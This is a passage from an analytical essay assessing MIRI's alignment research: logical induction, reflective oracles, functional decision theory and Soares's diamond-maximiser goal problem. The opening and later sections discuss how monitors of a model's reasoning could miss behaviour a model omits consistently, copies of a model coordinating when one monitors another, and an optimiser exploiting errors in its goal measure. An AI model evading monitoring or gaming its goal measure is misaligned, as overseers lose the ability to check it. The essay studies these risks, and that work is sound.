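1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

Developers could combine several such monitors with tests and limits on what the model is allowed to do. This is roughly Nanda's position, and the evidence so far does not refute it.

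However, the calculation assumes that the chances are independent, and two of the findings above give reason to doubt this. Habitual behaviour may never pass through the part of the network that a monitor reads, and a model that controls its written reasoning can leave the same thing out every time. The chance of noticing each step would then be close to zero, and fifty steps would give the monitor hardly more evidence than one.

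## Logical induction: what was proved and what use it has had

Even if neural networks are as opaque as MIRI feared, its choice of research made sense only if a principled theory or design was achievable and the people who build advanced AI would be able to use it. One of the problems on MIRI's 2014 agenda was how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical claims that it has not had time to check. In September 2016 five MIRI researchers published a partial solution, which they called logical induction, and it is a good test of both premises of the defence.

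### Being unsure about mathematics

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) ask the reader to imagine a computer whose program she knows. She may be unsure of its output because its input depends on a coin toss she didn't see. Or she may know the input but not have worked out what the program does with it, for example if it calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Enough thought will resolve the second kind of uncertainty, but not the first.

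Ordinary probability theory deals well with the coin and badly with the digit. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π really is a 7. This follows from the rules of arithmetic, so every true statement of arithmetic implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The law then requires

P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7)

Anyone who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as they are that one and one make two. They would have to know every logical consequence of their beliefs already, and no person or computer does. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. Later writers suggested relaxing the law until somebody proves that A implies B, but this does not settle what the probabilities should be before the proof, when people need them.

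An AI that rewrites its own code or designs a successor would face the same difficulty, because it would have to predict what a program will do without running it to the end.

### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. They picture a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence of arithmetic and a column for every day. Each day the reasoner fills in that day's column with prices between $0 and $1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.75 means a probability of 75%.

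Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems. In a simple version, by day *n* it has found every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner's task is to give high prices to sentences the process will eventually prove, and low prices to those it will refute, well before the process gets to them.

A trader is a computer program that reads the prices and decides how many shares to buy or sell. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. Its orders must also change without sudden jumps as the prices change.

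Most of the sentences a trader buys and sells are still unproved, so their true value is unknown. The definition therefore values the trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world is any way of marking the sentences true or false that follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems found so far. A trader exploits the market if its losses never exceed some fixed amount, on any day or in any plausible world, while its possible gains have no limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

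A trader can make money without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose it buys ten shares in each of two sentences, at 20 cents and 30 cents a share, for a total of $5. The process then proves that at least one of the sentences is true. The holdings are now worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if nobody can ever prove either sentence by itself.

The criterion is a weaker form of an old test of rationality, which a reasoner passes if nobody can make a Dutch book against her. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses her money however things turn out. A bookmaker can make one against anyone who doesn't know some logical fact that he knows, so only a reasoner who knows all of logic is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require safety only from bookmakers with limited computing time, and they count a reasoner as failing only if the bookmaker's winnings have no limit.

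### Buying theorems at 60 cents

Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For every number *n* there is a sentence "on input *n*, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Anyone can write down the thousandth sentence immediately, but proving it requires running the program on input 1,000, which may take an extremely long time.

Now suppose that the reasoner always prices the *n*th sentence at 0.60 on day *n*. A trader buys one share, waits until the process has proved that sentence, counts the share as $1, and only then buys another. After *k* proofs, while it holds one more unproved share, its total profit is

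worst case: 0.40k − 0.60

best case: 0.40k + 0.40

The trader is never down more than 60 cents, and its gains grow without limit, so it exploits the market. It could do the same at a price of 0.99, earning a cent at a time. The market therefore satisfies the criterion only if the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows. This means the reasoner eventually assigns a probability near 1 to an output of 0, 1 or 2 long before anyone has run the program on that input.

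The trader has to wait for each proof because otherwise its losses might have no limit. If the first proof takes one day, the second ten, the third a hundred and so on, a trader that bought a share every day would have seen only three of its 500 sentences proved by day 500. It would have made $1.20 on those three and spent $298.20 on shares in the other 497. In a plausible world where all the unproved sentences were false, it would have lost $297.

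Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of formulas without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can calculate prices that no efficient trader can exploit, and they described an algorithm that does so. It is not obvious that such prices could exist.

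The algorithm first lists every pair of a program and a time limit, so that every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list. On day *n* it considers only the first *n* of them. It then makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down a copy's orders whenever it might lose more than its budget in some plausible world. Finally, it combines the copies into one large firm, giving the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* a weight of 2^(−k−b). The most the firm can lose is

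sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b = $2

If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too. That copy has a small weight in the firm, but a small share of unlimited gains is still unlimited, so the firm would also exploit the market. The algorithm therefore only has to prevent the firm from doing so.

It does this by choosing prices after working out how the firm would respond to them. Let *p* be the price of a sentence and T(p) the number of shares the firm would buy, with a negative number for sales. The algorithm looks for a price that stays the same under the rule

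new price = p + T(p), kept between 0 and 1

For example, suppose the firm would buy 2 × (0.7 − p) shares at price p. At a price of 0.5 it would buy 0.4 of a share, and the rule would raise the price to 0.9. At 0.9 it would sell 0.4 of a share, and the rule would lower the price to 0.5. At 0.7 it would not trade, so the price would stay the same. If the firm wanted to buy at every price, the price would settle at 1, where buying a share can't make a profit.

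With many sentences, the firm's orders for one may depend on the prices of all the others. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a suitable set of prices still exists as long as the orders vary smoothly with the prices. The algorithm tries sets of prices until it finds one that limits the firm's gain on day *n* to at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. These gains never total more than a dollar, so the firm can't exploit the market, and neither can any efficient trader.

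Smooth trading also solves a paradox. The sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" is true if its price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy it. At 50 cents or more, it is false, so they should sell. If traders switched abruptly from buying to selling, no price would be stable. When their orders vary smoothly with the price, the price gets so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

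### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner of this kind. They designed their algorithm around only two of these, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten more follow.

In the long run, the probabilities become fully consistent with one another. If nobody has an efficient way to predict certain remote digits of π, the reasoner learns to give each a 10% chance of being a 7. If exactly one of three sentences is true, it learns to give them probabilities that add up to about 1, even when it can't tell which is true. It also learns what its own probabilities are.

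The reasoner learns to trust its later beliefs as well. Roughly, if it learned that it would one day consider a claim at least 95% likely, it would consider the claim at least 95% likely now. This addresses only part of the Löbian obstacle, because the theorem is about trusting beliefs, and an AI that builds a successor also has to trust the successor's choices.

A year later, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, argued that because so much follows from one criterion, the criterion probably captures part of what good reasoning about logic is. This is reasonable, because proving that the algorithm had ten desirable properties would have told us much less if they had written those properties into the definition.

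The algorithm lacks three of the other five properties and may lack the remaining two. It doesn't become certain of a general claim once it has seen every example, and no computable method can do this while keeping some of the properties the algorithm already has. It is also inefficient and can't choose which questions are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues were unsure whether it lets old evidence count in favour of a new theory, or whether it reasons sensibly about logically impossible suppositions. An agent needs this last ability to choose reliably between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill.

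### What the guarantees leave out

MIRI's announcement understated how slow the algorithm is by calling it "computable (though inefficient)". In their paper, Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal". To test one set of prices for 300 sentences, the algorithm may have to check 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) ways of marking them true or false, and it may have to test an enormous number of price sets each day.

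The guarantees also don't specify how long the reasoner will take to learn a pattern. If each proof takes ten times as long as the one before, the trader that pays 60 cents and waits buys the first theorem on day 1 and the second on day 2. The second takes ten days to prove, so the trader next buys on day 12. It buys the twelfth theorem, whose proof takes 100 billion days, or about 270 million years. Until that proof is finished, the trader has made 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a cleverer trader would profit faster, but they can give no computable limit on how long the market might stay wrong.

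"Logical Induction" also proves that a logical inductor would still satisfy the criterion if someone ruined its beliefs on the 23rd day by setting every price to zero, or did so on any finite number of days. A reasoner could therefore have nonsensical beliefs for a trillion days and still qualify, provided that it followed the algorithm afterwards. No test of finite length could therefore show whether a given system is a logical inductor.

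This is a serious weakness if the theory is meant to do for general reasoning what Shannon's idea of a complete search did for chess. A chess program that looks four moves ahead examines every line of play up to that depth, so a shortened search keeps part of what made the full search good. But a logical inductor stopped after a billion days keeps none of its guarantees. It might still work well in practice, as do many statistical methods whose theory covers only unlimited data, but the theorems would not be the reason to trust it.

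### Whether it brought a safe design closer

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They hoped engineers could build reliable systems more easily by relating their shortcuts to an ideal method known to work. Their precedent was Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which no computer can run exactly. Its basic recipe is to consult many experts, reward the accurate ones and penalise complexity. Similar recipes are now common in statistics and machine learning, but practitioners may not have needed Solomonoff's theory to find them.

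Logical induction lets a trader improve the prices just by detecting that two of them are inconsistent, whereas Solomonoff's experts have to predict what will happen next. For example, a trader could detect that a sentence and its double negation have different prices, without interpreting the sentence. This idea might be useful to someone building a practical system.

MIRI's claims became more modest. In 2018 Nate Soares wrote that logical inductors give "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics. He called this an interesting hint but not a full answer. The hint mattered because AI systems might also reason about mathematics in terms of probability. He explained that results like this were meant to reduce confusion, not to tell anyone directly how to build an aligned AI. Yet he also quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who recalled that MIRI had gone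 to paranoid lengths to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. She noted that it contained no practical engineering. MIRI evidently thought the result might help people build more powerful AI, but there is little sign so far that it has.

Theorists have continued to use logical induction. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. The paper explains why a simpler market, which pays out on a sentence only when someone proves it, would not have been enough. Prices in that market would reflect the chance that a sentence has a proof, so if a sentence could be neither proved nor refuted, both it and its negation would be worth nothing. In Garrabrant and colleagues' market, the sum of the two prices still approaches 1.

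As of October 2026, there was no widely known use of logical induction to design, train or check a neural network. An obscure attempt may exist, but a method that developers found useful would probably be better known after ten years. This is evidence against the premise that the people building advanced AI would use MIRI's results. It doesn't rule out later use, and a clearer concept may influence researchers who never run the algorithm.

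Logical induction gives better support to the idea that a principled theory was within reach. MIRI's researchers took a problem that Good had recognised by 1950 and published a substantial partial solution less than two years after announcing their agenda. Two of the five, Taylor and Andrew Critch, were among the three people MIRI had assigned to machine learning that May. Their result shows that mathematicians could make progress on at least one of the problems that might have seemed too vague in 2014. But a theory of belief is only part of a theory of an agent, which also needs goals and a way of making decisions, and nobody has found an efficient version of even this part.

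A fast version might not be transparent either. Its makers would know in advance why no efficient trader could exploit its prices for ever, but not necessarily why it gave a particular sentence a particular price, because the traders can be any efficient programs and a successful one might contain a trained neural network. People who use gradient descent are in a similar position. In 2013 Yudkowsky was willing to accept an opaque component if its learning rule was well understood and it only supplied beliefs. A logical inductor meets both conditions, so it could have been one component of the kind of architecture he wanted. It would not have supplied the parts that choose goals and actions, where he most wanted transparency.

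## Reflective oracles and functional decision theory

A logical inductor can predict what a computer program will do. Prediction is harder for an AI that shares its world with other AIs, because some of the programs it has to predict are trying to predict it. MIRI's researchers worked on reflective oracles to find out what such an agent could consistently believe about others as capable as itself, and on functional decision theory to find out how it should choose when others can foresee its choice.

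### Two players who simulate each other

In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each pick heads or tails. The first player wins if they pick the same side, and the second wins if they don't. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, asked what happens if both players are computer programs with unlimited computing power and a copy of each other's code. The first program could run the second to see what it will pick. But the second starts by running the first, which starts by running the second, and neither ever picks anything.

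Now suppose that each program could predict the other without running it. If the first were going to pick heads, the second would predict this and pick tails. The first would predict that and pick tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it would pick heads. The same reasoning rules out tails.

Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting players choose at random. In Matching Pennies, each should pick heads half the time. But they treat players as special objects and begin by listing them, whereas real players are physical things, like rocks or clouds. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted an agent that could treat other agents as an ordinary part of its surroundings. AIXI can't do this because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so it never considers a world with a second AIXI in it.

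### An oracle that may toss a coin

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. Fallenstein and colleagues defined one that answers questions of the form "does machine M output 1 with probability greater than p?" Here M is a program that always finishes with a 0 or a 1, and it may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle follows three rules:

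- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, it answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

Letting the oracle answer at random prevents a paradox. Consider a machine that asks the oracle whether the machine will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

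If q < 1/2, then 1 − q > 1/2, so the oracle must always answer yes and q = 1.

If q > 1/2, then 1 − q < 1/2, so the oracle must always answer no and q = 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so q = 1/2. The machine then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer by tossing a fair coin. The odds depend on the machine; if its query used a probability of 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 30% of the time.

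It is harder to show that one oracle can handle every machine at once, including machines that ask about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues imagine two infinite tables. The answer table gives the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question. The machine table gives the probability that each machine outputs 1. They then define a way to correct any pair of tables:

- In the answer table, enter 1 where the machine table gives a probability above p and 0 where it gives one below p. Where it gives exactly p, any number from 0 to 1 will do.
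- In the machine table, run each machine for one step and work out its probability from the entry for the state it is now in. If that step consults the oracle, use the answer table to weigh the two possible results.

If this correction can leave a pair of tables unchanged, the pair's answer table describes a reflective oracle. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. It extends Brouwer's theorem, which Garrabrant and colleagues used for logical induction, to rules that allow a range of results, provided that the range has no gaps. Without randomisation, the correct answer would jump from 0 to 1 as the machine's probability passed p, but randomisation fills that gap by allowing the values in between.

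This proof doesn't show how to find the oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a search for one. The computer builds a rough table of answers to the first k questions, checks it by running the machines for k steps, then extends it to the next question with twice the precision. If no extension passes the check, it goes back and tries a different table. The answers eventually converge to those of a reflective oracle, but there is no general way to tell how long this will take.

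### From the oracle to a Nash equilibrium

An agent with two options, 0 and 1, can use the oracle to choose the better one. It writes a small machine that works out how good each option would be and outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

where u₁ and u₀ are the expected values of the options on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is above 1/2 exactly when option 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether it is, and takes option 1 if the answer is yes. It never has to run the machine, so it can't get stuck in an endless simulation.

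In Matching Pennies, let *a* be the probability that the first player picks heads and *b* the probability that the second does. The first player wins with probability *b* by picking heads and 1 − b by picking tails. If heads is option 1, its machine outputs 1 with probability (b − (1 − b) + 1) / 2, which is just *b*. The same calculation for the second player gives 1 − a. The oracle's rules therefore require

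b > 1/2 → a = 1,  b < 1/2 → a = 0

a < 1/2 → b = 1,  a > 1/2 → b = 0

Only a = b = 1/2 satisfies all four conditions, so each player chooses between its two moves with equal probability, as game theorists recommend, although nobody programmed the players to do so.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents like these always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only her own. Some games have several equilibria. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. For each equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads the players to it, so the oracle they share determines which one they play. Real agents don't share an oracle, so each driver would still have to find out which side the other was going to take.

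### A grain of truth

So far, the agents know how the other players' programs work. It would be more realistic for them to learn this by playing. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who repeat a game forever will come close to a Nash equilibrium if each acts optimally given her beliefs and those beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that she assigns a nonzero probability to what the others are actually doing.

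A list of possible strategies that satisfies this condition for every player is hard to find. Each player's best strategy depends on what she believes about the list, but that strategy must also be on the list, or the other players will have ruled it out from the start.

A small list of strategies can include the best response to an opponent who is using one of them. Suppose two people repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with each other or defect. Strategy *t* is to cooperate until round *t*, or until the other person defects, and then to defect forever. Someone who believes her opponent is following one of these strategies should cooperate until he seems likely enough to defect soon, and defect from then on, which is also a strategy on the list. But if she thinks he might be playing tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, her best strategy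 is no longer on the list.

Leike and colleagues used a much longer list of every strategy that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out. The list includes everything an ordinary computer could do. It also includes the best strategy for any reasonable beliefs about the list, because a program can find that strategy by asking the oracle which of its options is better. An agent can therefore take seriously the possibility that its opponents reason as it does.

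The agents may still play badly if they don't know what game they are in. In one of the paper's examples, two agents play Matching Pennies without being told the rules. The first repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two-thirds of the time, while the second always picks heads. The second could win every round by playing the opposite of the first, but it started out almost certain that playing tails would mean no reward ever again. It therefore never tries tails and can't discover its mistake.

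Leike and colleagues solved this with Thompson sampling. From time to time, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, favoring the more probable ones, and acts as if it were true. Sooner or later the second player would pick tails and discover that nothing terrible happens. If all the agents do this, they will almost certainly come as close as you like to a Nash equilibrium eventually. But an agent that experiments this way could also discover that an action is fatal by taking it. This is a strange property for a model of safe AI, though Leike and colleagues don't claim that their agents are safe.

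They called their solution "purely theoretical", though they hoped it might lead to practical methods. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the earlier paper hadn't fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game, and they provided one. They also described an agent that predicts its own actions, with consistent beliefs about them, and so doesn't have to plan.

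Another recent paper, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), applies similar tools to agents that learn alongside one another. It proves that a universal predictor exists that can consider whole universes containing agents that use the same predictor. AIXI lacked this ability. Language models also learn by predicting, so this is closer to modern machine learning than the 2015 work, but a proof that a predictor exists is far from a method for training one.

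### The twin and the predictor

The agents of 2015 follow causal decision theory, which means that they choose the action that would cause the best outcome. This can go badly when they meet copies of themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the example of an agent and a twin who reasons exactly as she does. In separate rooms, each chooses whether to cooperate or defect:

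| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Agent gets nothing, twin gets $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent gets $1,001,000, twin gets nothing | $1,000 each |

Her choice doesn't affect her twin's, and she gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever he does. A causal decision theorist therefore defects. So does her twin, and they get $1,000 each. Yudkowsky and Soares think she should recognize that her twin is going through the same reasoning, and ask which conclusion would be best if they both reached it. If they both conclude that they should cooperate, each gets $1 million.

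The three decision theories all tell an agent to maximise expected value. They differ in what she should suppose when she considers an action *a*. If V is the value of the outcome, she should choose the action with the highest

evidential: E(V | I do a)

causal: E(V | do(I do a))

functional: E(V | do(my decision function outputs a))

The vertical bar means "given that". An evidential decision theorist asks how things would probably turn out if she learned that she had done *a*. The operator "do", from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means changing one thing and whatever depends on it while leaving the rest alone. A causal decision theorist changes her physical action in this way. A functional decision theorist changes the output of the calculation that leads to the action, and so also changes the output wherever else that calculation is done.

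Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows the difference this makes. A clear box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

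A causal decision theorist reasons that her choice can't change what is in the box. If *p* is the probability that it is full, she compares

closed box only: p × $1,000,000

both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

She takes both, the predictor almost always sees this coming, and she usually leaves with $1,000. A functional decision theorist reasons that the predictor worked out what her decision function would do. If that function had a different output, the prediction would probably have been different too. She compares

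closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and takes only the closed box. The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good. With these prizes, taking one box comes out ahead once she is right more than 50.05% of the time.

### A letter about termites

An evidential decision theorist also takes one box, because doing so would be good evidence that the box is full. She and the functional decision theorist disagree in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail. The agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether this is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

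- There are no termites, and she will pay.
- There are termites, and she will not pay.

The letter arrives and explains all this. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she pays, she can't have termites, and if she refuses, she must have them. She would much rather lose $1,000 than a million, so she pays.

But her payment has no effect on the termites. Suppose that 1% of houses have them. Someone who always pays gets the letter whenever her house is sound, and someone who always refuses gets it only when her house is infested. Their average losses are

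always pays: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

always refuses: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Paying gets a person only a letter with good news in it. A functional decision theorist refuses to pay, because changing the output of her decision function would change whether she got the letter but not whether she had termites. A causal decision theorist also refuses.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe cases in which only the functional decision theorist does well. In one, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers her a lift if she promises to pay $1,000 in town. The driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Once in town, neither a causal nor an evidential decision theorist would see any reason to pay. They know this, so they can't promise sincerely, and the driver usually leaves them behind. A functional decision theorist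 would pay, so she usually gets the lift.

### Whether the richer agent is the rational one

Causal decision theorists have long argued that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. A predictor could give a million dollars to anyone who always takes the first option in alphabetical order, but that wouldn't make it rational to choose alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that their predictor responds only to what people decide, regardless of how they reach the decision, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

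Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair" if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in it, and say they know of no fair problem in which a rival theory systematically does better than functional decision theory. But they can't define fairness precisely. They describe a game that punishes anyone who does the same as a copy of a particular functional decision theorist. She always loses, while people who follow other theories may win. The game seems unfair to her, even though the punishment depends only on behaviour. Without a precise definition, it is hard to test the claim that functional decision theory does at least as well as its rivals on every fair problem.

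Their argument against causal decision theory is stronger than their argument for a replacement. They imagine that Death, whose predictions are perfect, tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow and has already written down where she will be. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and someone offers her a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict the coin, so letting it decide gives her a 50% chance of survival, and she values survival at $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist turns down the coin. Although she knows Death will find her in whichever city she chooses, she compares the cities as if his location were independent of her choice, so one of them always seems to offer at least a 50% chance without the coin.

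Functional decision theorists have to accept some odd behaviour too. Suppose a blackmailer can run a program that will publish a secret and cost the agent $1,000,000 unless she pays him $1,000. He runs it only if he predicts that she will pay. A functional decision theorist refuses to pay, and so is rarely blackmailed. Now suppose he wrongly predicts that 0.09% of the people who would refuse will pay. Refusing costs her $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so she should refuse. But if he makes this mistake about her, she will receive a blackmail letter and lose $1,000,000 to save $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result because it is better to be the kind of agent who refuses. A critic can agree with that and still think she should pay once she has the letter.

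### When two systems compute the same function

The philosophers Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill have written critiques of functional decision theory. One of the main objections to the theory is that nobody has said when two real systems compute the same function. For example, one calculator may show 2 ÷ 3 as 0.667 and another as 0.6666667. Whether they compute the same function depends on how strictly the function is described, and nothing in the circuits shows how strict the description should be.

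Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a predictor who models the agent's reasoning from a mere statistical link, but functional decision theory doesn't define this distinction, and its advice can depend on it. Their example of a statistical link is an imaginary lesion that makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer. Smoking doesn't cause the cancer, so giving it up would be pointless. But suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a questionnaire about people's hobbies and is right 99% of the time. If the questionnaire counts as a crude model of the agent's reasoning, she should take one box, and if it is more like the lesion, she should take both.

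Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated part of this objection. They point out that people are good at noticing when someone is predicting them and working out how their choices affect what others expect. Mathematicians can also reason about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even if it later turns out to be true. So they consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They note that a causal decision theorist needs a map of causes before she can use her theory, and they ask for a similar map of what depends on what.

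The comparison with causal decision theory only partly works, because Pearl explained how to find a map of causes through observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no such method, and call this "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory. The appeal to human ability is an odd defence for MIRI, which set out to explain abilities like this one. A philosopher who wants advice about Newcomb's problem can assume the missing map is given, but a programmer would have to write the code that produces it.

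Logical induction may not help either. A functional decision theorist who will take one box has to consider what would follow if her decision function output the decision to take two. That supposition is logically impossible, and the logical induction algorithm may not handle it.

The theory has had little academic testing. Rice and Manheim observed in 2022 that academic philosophers mostly compare causal and evidential decision theory, whereas MIRI worked almost entirely on functional decision theory, and that no academic field had fully evaluated research of this type. In one exception, *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) made the three theories compete in a simulated population and argues that functional decision theory also does well in more ordinary games. But the simulation can't answer the objection, because its programmer already knows which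 agents are running the same code.

### What a developer could do with them

Both results deserve to be taken seriously as philosophy. Leike and colleagues made progress on a problem that had been open since 1993, though others had to complete the proof. Functional decision theory gives attractive answers in cases where its two older rivals each go wrong, but it lacks an essential part. But the bet on theory depends on whether such results also make advanced AI safer.

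To use reflective oracles to predict how several trained networks would behave together, a developer would need to know each network's goals, because the equilibrium depends on them. If the networks are opaque, she doesn't know their goals. She would also have to assume that the networks choose well given those goals, which real networks often don't.

Fallenstein and colleagues made a smaller claim in 2015, that a model of an agent with unlimited computing power inside its own world might help researchers tell apart two sources of error. Real agents make mistakes because they have limited computing power and because they are part of the world they reason about. This is a reasonable use for an idealised model, but it helps people understand agents in general more than it helps them check a particular network. Daniel Dewey's complaint that AIXI had not proved useful for real systems applies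 here too.

Functional decision theory has a more obvious connection with current AI, because companies run many copies of the same model at once, and a model can now deal with a copy of itself in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in 2017 that programs are easier to copy and predict than people, and that programmers would often base their own decisions on what they expected an AI to do. If a developer used one copy of a model to monitor another, it would help to know whether the copies would treat their decisions as linked.

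But she couldn't simply install the theory in a neural network. She could train the network to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but an evidential decision theorist also takes one box, and so does a network that has memorised the popular answer. Many rules fit the same behaviour, and so do many goals.

Even if she succeeded, the network might not be any safer. Functional decision theory is a method for getting more of whatever the agent wants, but it doesn't determine what the agent wants. An AI with a harmful goal would become harder to threaten and better at cooperating with its copies. MIRI seems to have been aware of a risk like this. In the 2018 post by Nate Soares, Anna Salamon recalls that MIRI worried that an earlier version of the theory might be dangerous, as it later did about logical induction.

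Rice and Manheim report a more modest case for this research from the computer scientist Wei Dai, who thinks decision theory can help people understand how an AI might fail because of a flaw in the way it makes decisions. In XOR blackmail, for example, an AI that reasons like an evidential decision theorist might hand over money or access to a computer to anyone who sends it the right piece of good news. A developer can test a trained network for this weakness without knowing how the network works or settling which decision theory is correct. She would need many versions of the problem, disguised so that the network didn't recognise the puzzle, and would learn only how it behaved in those versions.

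## Whether a principled alternative was within reach

Logical induction is a theory of belief, and functional decision theory is a theory of choice. An agent also needs a goal about things in the world. In MIRI's 2015 fundraising post, Soares used the example of diamonds to argue that nobody knew how to give a computer such a goal, even with unlimited computing power.

### A machine that makes diamonds

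Soares imagined a computer the size of Jupiter, with internet access and some robotic factories. Its only task is to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible. He defined diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Programmers can solve a related problem in principle. Suppose that an indestructible box shows the computer pictures, asks questions about them and scores its answers. The computer can treat every possible program *h* as a hypothesis about the box and throw out those that have made a wrong prediction. It gives the rest a weight that halves with each extra bit of length, then carries out the plan with the highest

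value = sum over all h of 2^(−length of h) × (score that h predicts for the plan)

The computer only runs these programs and reads off the score, so it never has to understand them. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the best plan would very likely be to break it open and make it give the top score forever.

With diamonds, the computer has no score to read. The last term would have to be the amount of diamond in the world that *h* describes, but *h* is a program that predicts what the computer's cameras will record. One program might do this by simulating a warehouse full of diamonds, and another by simulating a large photograph of that warehouse. Both predict the same images, so the computer would have to look inside the programs to see which contains more diamond. Nobody knows how to write instructions for finding the simulated carbon atoms in an arbitrary program. Soares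 therefore wanted a way to learn world models that are "inspectable".

The instructions would also have to keep working when the computer's model of physics changes. The computer might start with a model that describes the world as atoms, then discover that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. If its goal refers to carbon atoms and the new model lists only the smaller particles, the computer must work out which arrangements of them count as carbon. People easily keep track of what a diamond is as they learn physics, but nobody has written down how they do it.

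In the comments, one reader attributed the puzzle to the assumption of unlimited computing power. A computer with limited power would never replace its whole model with one made of particles. It would keep several models and use the detailed ones only when the added precision justified the extra computation. Its builders would still have to make sure that "carbon" in the rough model matched the right things in the detailed one. But anyone building general AI would face that problem, and the reader expected ordinary machine learning research to solve it. Cannell thought the hard part was defining diamond at all. The concept depends on a person's whole picture of the world, and anyone who could transfer that much into a machine might as well give it a better goal. Soares replied that he would readily accept an answer that relied heavily on statistical modelling.

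The reader's prediction has held up quite well. Language models can discuss diamonds as jewels, as crystals and as arrangements of electrons, although nobody programmed them to connect these descriptions. Interpretability researchers can often find a concept like this inside a network and measure how active it is. One might hope to build the diamond machine by telling it to choose the plan that most activates its concept of diamond.

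A measurement that is good enough for observers may not be good enough as a goal. Suppose the reading is badly wrong for one plan in a million, and shows a universe full of diamonds when there are none. Someone who checks a thousand ordinary plans will probably never see the error. A computer that searches a billion plans will find about a thousand such errors, and will choose them over any plan with an accurate but lower reading. Machine learning has supplied much of the world model that Soares said was missing, but not a reliable way to define a goal in terms of something in that model.

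### Whether a readable design would stay readable

Soares's diamond machine has to identify carbon in its own model of the world. The opacity argument also requires that people can identify it there, and choosing a more transparent type of program doesn't guarantee that they can.

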